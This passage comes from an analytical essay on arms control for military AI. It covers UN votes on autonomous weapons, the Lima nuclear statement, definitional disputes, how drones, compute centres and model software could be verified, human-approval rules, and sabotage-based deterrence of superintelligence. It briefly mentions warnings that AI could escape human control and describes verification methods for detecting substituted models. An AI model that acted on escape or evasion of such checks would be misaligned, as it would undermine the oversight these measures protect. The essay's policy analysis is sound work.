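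The United States favours voluntary norms and had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Russia, by contrast, maintains that existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and that any discussion must balance humanitarian concerns against defence needs. It also blocked the agenda on the first day, and delegates heard that its negotiators had no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind.

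Fear of a rival could explain both positions, since a government that expects others to cheat will not want to bind itself, but ambition would explain them equally well. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, blamed domestic interests, accusing the opponents of serving "tech bosses and arms profiteers", according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

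In Coe and Vaynman's model, states that would welcome a limit but fear inspection should accept the limit and then argue over access for inspectors. In Geneva, states argued over whether to negotiate and whether the result could bind them. That looks more like Oye's Deadlock, in which at least one side prefers no agreement, than like a failure of verification. The evidence is weak, though, because a government that sees no way to verify a rule has little reason to discuss access.

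Løvold and other campaigners want to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, where no single country could veto it. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in the 1990s, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the resulting treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make the weapons less respectable, but it would mostly bind countries that were not going to build many.

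### Votes at the United Nations

Votes in the UN General Assembly show the balance of opinion more clearly than the Geneva talks do, because no country has a veto in the Assembly. They also commit countries to less, since the Assembly's resolutions are not binding.

| Subject and date | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, committee vote, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
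| Autonomous weapons, committee vote, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| Autonomous weapons, full Assembly, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Military AI in general, full Assembly, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command systems, full Assembly, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |

The 2023 figures come from Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, the 2024 figures from Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), and the 2025 figures from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Support for the resolution on autonomous weapons was much the same in 2026, at 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

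The total stayed steady, but some votes changed. The United States neither opposed the 2024 resolution nor abstained on it, but it voted against the 2025 resolution, alongside Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi. China abstained both times.

Fifteen countries abstained in the final vote of 2024. Six of them were Ukraine, Poland, Romania, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all have good reason to fear Russia and might want autonomous weapons to offset its larger army. A year later, of the six, only Poland still abstained, and none voted against. It is very unlikely that they had become less afraid of Russia. The two resolutions were worded differently, so the wording may have affected their votes more than the threat from Russia did.

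### The American and Chinese statement on nuclear weapons

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed in Lima the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such statement by the two countries. The short statement set no rules for testing or design and gave neither side a way to check the other's compliance. Neither government was planning to let a machine launch its missiles, so both could affirm this without changing their plans.

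The 2025 resolution on nuclear command systems went further, demanding human control over the whole system of command, control and communications, including any AI in it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, all nuclear-armed, voted against it. The resolution also included the goal of totally eliminating nuclear weapons, which is reason enough for some of them to oppose it, so their votes do not mean that they want machines to decide on nuclear war.

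The two texts differ most over the steps before a launch. A promise about the "decision to use" nuclear weapons still allows governments to let AI interpret radar warnings, estimate an enemy's intentions and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide would keep the promise made in Lima even if all the information about the attack came from AI. The experiments with language models suggest that AI advice may itself be dangerous.

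The United States and China had made little further diplomatic progress on military AI by the middle of 2026. In *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, Yang (2026) reported on a lecture given in Beijing that summer by Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute. Geiss conceded that a global convention was unrealistic for now and suggested a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. He hoped the two countries would take this up but did not say they were already discussing it. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese colonel, said at the same event that the two countries should lead in making rules.

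Unofficial exchanges are easier to find. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, for example, an American and a Chinese author suggest steps the two governments could take. Such work can prepare ideas for official talks, but its authors cannot commit an army to anything.

### Degrees of autonomy

A treaty has to specify what it limits, but governments do not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Horowitz and Kahn (2026), two former Pentagon staff, point out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that the September text from Geneva characterises these weapons but does not yet define them. People use the term for anything from a cruise missile that can fly without satellite navigation to a machine that chooses whom to kill and when.

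Horowitz and Kahn think people should ask how autonomous a weapon is, rather than whether it is autonomous. A weapon is more autonomous the more discretion it has in selecting and attacking targets, which depends partly on the technology and partly on how people decide to use it. Weapons have had some autonomy for a long time. An American inventor built a light-chasing "electric dog" in 1916 and promised that the same method would guide torpedoes. In the 1980s, the United States fielded defences that detect and shoot at incoming missiles faster than any person could.

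The table applies the usual test, whether a weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action, to four kinds of system.

| System | What people decide | What the machine decides | Is it an autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided bomb of the Vietnam War | Which bridge to hit | How to steer | No |
| AI that recommends targets | Whether to attack | Which targets to suggest | No, because it is not a weapon |
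| Missile defence in automatic mode | When to switch it on | Which incoming missiles to shoot down | Yes |
| Drone that carries on alone if it loses contact | The area and type of target | Which target to hit, if the enemy jams its radio | Only when jammed |

A ban on everything in the last two rows would take away defences that armed forces have used for forty years, but a narrow ban might cover nothing. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva group, China listed features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon, including that nobody could stop it once it had started, that it killed indiscriminately, and that it could teach itself new functions beyond what people expected. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so banning it would require armed forces to give up very little. Each government would therefore like a definition that leaves its own weapons out.

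The choice of words already matters inside the United States. A public dispute in 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic was partly about the difference between the company's term, "fully autonomous weapons", and the Pentagon's term, "autonomous weapon systems".

A line may still be possible, since arms control has often drawn lines across things that vary by degree. The INF Treaty banned missiles with a range of 500 kilometres and permitted those with a range of 499. Outsiders can estimate a missile's range from its size and fuel, and a battleship's tonnage from its dimensions, but a weapon's discretion depends on its program and its orders, which are harder to inspect. If inspectors could measure discretion as easily as tonnage, diplomats would probably agree on a threshold, so much of the problem of definition is a problem of verification.

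Horowitz and Kahn also distinguish three stages of military action: deciding to start an operation, choosing targets during it, and using a particular weapon. Rules on autonomous weapons apply only to the third stage. An army could therefore obey all of them while AI picked nearly every target and tired officers approved the list.

### What inspectors could check

A treaty on military AI could limit drones, computing centres, software, or how armed forces use any of them. An outsider can learn much more about some of these four than about others. The entries in the table are rough judgements.

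| Object of control | What a rival can see without consent | What inspection would reveal | How fast a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | Large factories, imports of parts, wreckage | Numbers and designs, but also stores, bases and suppliers | Days to build more, minutes to change the software |
| Computing centres | Buildings, power lines, cooling equipment, chip sales | The number of chips and their work, but also business and intelligence secrets | A year or more to build one, hours to change its use |
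| Software | Almost nothing | The program, and therefore how to deceive it | Minutes to copy, hide or replace it |
| Rules of use | The effects of attacks, and some radio traffic | Orders and records, but also tactics | As long as it takes to give an order |

Numerical limits worked for battleships because the ships were few, large and slow to build. Ukraine makes roughly 15,000 drones a day, and at that rate a state could produce a secret force of 100,000 in a week. Many of the parts also go into civilian drones, so an inspector who found a warehouse full of motors would not know what they were for. Wreckage is more informative because it can show which chip and camera a drone carried, but it is available only after someone has used the weapon.

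Computing centres are much more like the things that past treaties limited. The largest use as much electricity as a city, and they need substations and cooling plants that satellites can photograph. A few manufacturers make nearly all of the most advanced chips, so their sales give a rough total for each country. A limit on the number of chips in a declared building would be fairly easy to check, but a ban on military work there would be harder to check because the same chips can run a customer-service program or plan air strikes.

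Limiting large computing centres, which are the easiest objects to inspect, would also do little about autonomous weapons such as drones. As Horowitz and Kahn explain, the AI inside a weapon has to be narrow and predictable, and runs on the weapon itself. Training such a program takes far less computing than training a large language model. Controls on computing centres therefore suit agreements about the most capable general-purpose systems, such as the pause Gan modelled or limits on the large models that advise commanders.

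Nuclear missile inspectors sometimes got around such problems by measuring one physical property, such as the neutrons they counted under the INF Treaty. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent yet. Three warheads emit more neutrons than one, whatever their owner wants, but no law of physics makes a forbidden program behave differently from a permitted one until it acts. The two can run on the same chip and draw almost the same power.

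Researchers have tested some substitutes. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes one. A developer records its training data and saves copies of the model at intervals during training. A verifier then repeats a few stretches of the training and checks that each leads from one saved copy to the next. In the paper's experiments, this caught all known methods of faking such a record. *DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) covers models already in use. Two chips running the same model produce slightly different results, which can hide a substitution. By fixing the random choices a model makes when it writes, Karvonen and colleagues could almost always detect a compressed version of the model within 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs.

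These results are useful to two parties who have agreed on what to check. In both methods, however, the verifier needs a copy of the model or a trusted machine that holds one, and a military model is itself the secret that needs protecting. The transparency-security trade-off therefore remains unless both sides can trust the machine. Neither method can find an undeclared computing centre, so governments would still depend on satellites, records of chip sales and spies to do that.

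### A rule that a human must approve each attack

Many proposals to regulate autonomous weapons mainly require a person to approve each attack. Suppose two rivals accept this rule and both use a drone with a camera, a radio and a small chip.

Under the lawful program, the drone searches an area, sends an operator a picture of anything that looks like an armoured vehicle, and waits for approval before attacking. The unlawful program is the same except that it also attacks if no answer arrives within ten seconds. The difference may be one number in a settings file, where zero means "wait for ever". Both drones have the same shape, weight, range and cost, and they behave identically whenever the radio works.

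If inspectors examined 100 drones chosen at random from a stock of 10,000, and 1 per cent of the stock had an illegal part, such as an oversized warhead, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. They would learn almost nothing about the drones' software, even if they examined all 10,000, because the owner can install the lawful program before they arrive and the unlawful one after they leave.

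A short code calculated from a program can serve as its fingerprint, because almost any change to the program changes the code. A drone fleet's owner could deposit the fingerprint of the lawful program, and a sealed chip in each drone could block any other program. Inspectors would not need to read the program every time, though someone they trusted would have to read it once. But the owner has the drones in its own workshops for years and can replace the chip. It also needs to update the program often. Ukrainian manufacturers, for example, change their products within weeks, and someone would have to check each update in the middle of a war.

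Inspectors might catch some violations after the fact by comparing records of approval with attacks. Each operator could sign every approval with a private digital key. But the owner controls the keys, so a program could sign in the operator's place. A complete list of attacks would also show the enemy how the army fights.

Radio traffic gives outsiders their best clue to whether a drone chose its own target. If a drone hits a moving vehicle while jamming has cut every link to its operator, the operator cannot have approved that target at that moment. But some drones are controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect, and an operator may have chosen the vehicle before losing contact. A suspicious government might therefore collect many odd incidents without proving anything, because each could have an innocent explanation.

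The rule also gives armies a reason to break it. Once the enemy jams its communications, a drone that has to wait for permission is useless, while one that can act alone may still win the fight. The submarine rules of the 1930s had the same defect. Governments are unlikely to keep to a limit in a serious war if doing so puts them at a disadvantage, even when they signed it in good faith.

Lack of people is a weaker objection to requiring human approval than it seems. Ferguson argues that no human organisation could direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day. Approving 300,000 attacks at one minute each would take 5,000 hours, or 625 people on eight-hour shifts, which a large army could spare. But attacks do not arrive evenly. If 5,000 drones found targets in the same minute, the army would need 5,000 operators ready at once, and commanders would be tempted to give them less time. An operator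 with five seconds for each picture satisfies the rule but adds little judgement. For this reason the Red Cross asks for "meaningful" human control, which makes the rule more worthwhile but even harder to check.

A state could change the setting on all its drones overnight, leaving its rival almost no time to respond beforehand, but the rival could do the same the next night. Unless the first day decided the war, cheating would gain little, and the threat of retaliation could sustain restraint, as it did with poison gas in the Second World War. Violations were easier to detect with gas, because soldiers knew when the enemy had used it.

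### Measures that need no inspectors

Governments can also try to prevent accidents without limiting each other's weapons. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as exchanging information or warning of exercises, that make an unintended war less likely. In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea. Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for uncrewed vessels and aircraft in *AI and International Stability* (2021). A navy would tell others how its uncrewed ships behave when approached, so that a foreign captain would not mistake a programmed turn for an attack.

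Such an agreement is largely self-enforcing. A navy that gave false information about its ships would increase the risk of an unwanted collision, and would gain nothing unless it was planning an attack. The two sides have to reveal only how their ships will act, not their programs. The rules can apply to everything without a crew, so the sides do not have to agree on what counts as autonomous.

Confidence-building measures reduce fear of war but do little to reduce fear of the rival. Two governments could exchange all this information and still build drones as fast as their factories allowed. Participation is also uneven. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. More than fifty countries joined, but China and Russia did not, so the declaration is least useful between rivals, where an accident would be most dangerous.

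Rules on use go further, because they restrict what armed forces do. Vaynman and Volpe recommend them for AI because other states could detect a violation from its effects. This works only if the effects show what happened. To enforce a ban on autonomous attacks on people, which Jurist lists among the aims of Stop Killer Robots, investigators would have to work out from wreckage and bodies whether anyone had approved an attack. They would also have to tell a deliberate violation from a fault in the program, which the accused state would probably claim.

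Rules that do not depend on software would be easier to check. For example, two nuclear powers could agree to keep all uncrewed aircraft and submarines, whether autonomous or remotely controlled, away from each other's missile submarines and command posts. Radar and sonar would detect at least some violations, and inspectors would not need to examine any code. Such a rule would not restrict most military AI, but it would cover its use near nuclear forces, where a mistake could do the most harm.

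Geiss said in Beijing that countries already broadly accept that the laws of war apply to AI weapons, that people should keep control over the use of force, and that AI should be kept out of nuclear command. The 2025 votes suggest that nuclear powers are less supportive of the last principle when it is written down in detail.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Another proposal relies on the threat of sabotage instead of agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang expect that if a state tries to dominate the world by building superintelligence first, its rivals will sabotage the attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction.

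The sabotage could begin with spies who quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, the rivals could launch cyberattacks on the computing centre or its power supply, and as a last resort bomb it. Because every great power could do this to the others, none should expect its project to succeed, so all have a reason to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already true to some extent. They recommend making the situation more stable by clarifying in advance which projects would bring which response, and by building computing centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

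The idea is attractive partly because it requires no trust or treaty. It relies on unilateral monitoring, so no government has to admit inspectors. It also gives a government that fears losing the race an alternative to speeding up its own development. Since computing centres are large and fragile, threatening to damage one is more believable than threatening to start a nuclear war.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is nevertheless misleading. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which everyone would notice, whereas a threat of sabotage depends on detecting progress in a laboratory. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that governments cannot observe this progress reliably. A breakthrough might come from a better method rather than a larger computing centre, so a government could miss the decisive project,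 or bomb an ordinary commercial one in a panic.

An agreement does not strictly need perfect information, because a government planning a secret project would risk billions of dollars, and perhaps its safety, if it were caught. But Coe and Vaynman's game suggests that milder punishments are more credible but deter less. In the earlier example, conflict destroyed 2 units of value, and an agreement needed a detection chance of 0.27. If conflict took the form of sabotage and destroyed only 1 unit, with the other values unchanged, the detection chance needed would rise to 0.66. This calculation leaves out that sabotage also destroys some of what the cheater hoped to gain, but that helps only if the damage lasts, and bombing a building does not destroy a program that its developers have copied elsewhere.

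Threatening to attack a rival's computing centres to prevent superintelligence would do almost nothing to limit drones and other ordinary military AI. No rival would risk war to delay a program that fits on a small chip and could be rewritten by hundreds of companies. The threat might also worsen the security dilemma. A state preparing such an attack needs spies, hackers and missiles that can reach the computing centres, and its rival cannot know that they are only for preventing superintelligence.

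### Whether fear of catastrophe leads to agreement

Fear of war helped produce the test ban of 1963 and the inspections of the INF Treaty. Some people hope that fear of an AI catastrophe will lead to similar agreements, but the record so far supports this only for promises that require little sacrifice.

The Lima statement is the best candidate for an agreement produced by fear. The two governments distrusted each other on almost everything else in 2024, yet they jointly stated that they did not want a machine to start a nuclear war. They may have feared a shared disaster, but both gave up so little that a wish to look responsible would have been enough. The nuclear vote of 2025 was a harder test, because the resolution would have restricted systems that governments may want to automate. Six nuclear powers voted against it, although an accident could harm all of them.

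In Geneva, the countries most alarmed by autonomous weapons were mostly ones that don't build them. None of the seven sponsors of a protocol is a major drone producer, so they were asking others to accept most of the burden. Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil said that failure to agree would be "terrible for human beings". The opponents may not have believed this. American and Russian planners see an autonomous drone as a more efficient way to destroy a tank, and they fear an enemy having more of them.

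Horowitz and Kahn help explain the gap by arguing that the debates about autonomous weapons and the safety of the most capable AI concern different problems. Warnings that AI could escape human control or kill everyone are about the most capable AI. A government could take them very seriously and still see no reason to limit narrow programs that guide drones. Where the fear does apply, it can encourage an agreement but can also weaken one. In Gan's model, a leader that expects a race to end in disaster can no longer threaten to race.

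A serious accident could change this, as the Cuban missile crisis did. If autonomous ships or aircraft fired on each other without orders and two nuclear powers came close to war, their leaders might want rules about uncrewed forces near each other's borders. The drafting group in Geneva will meet through 2028, so they would at least have a text to work from. If the United States or Russia changed its position after such an accident, while its rival's forces stayed as strong as before, fear of war would explain the change better than reassurance would.
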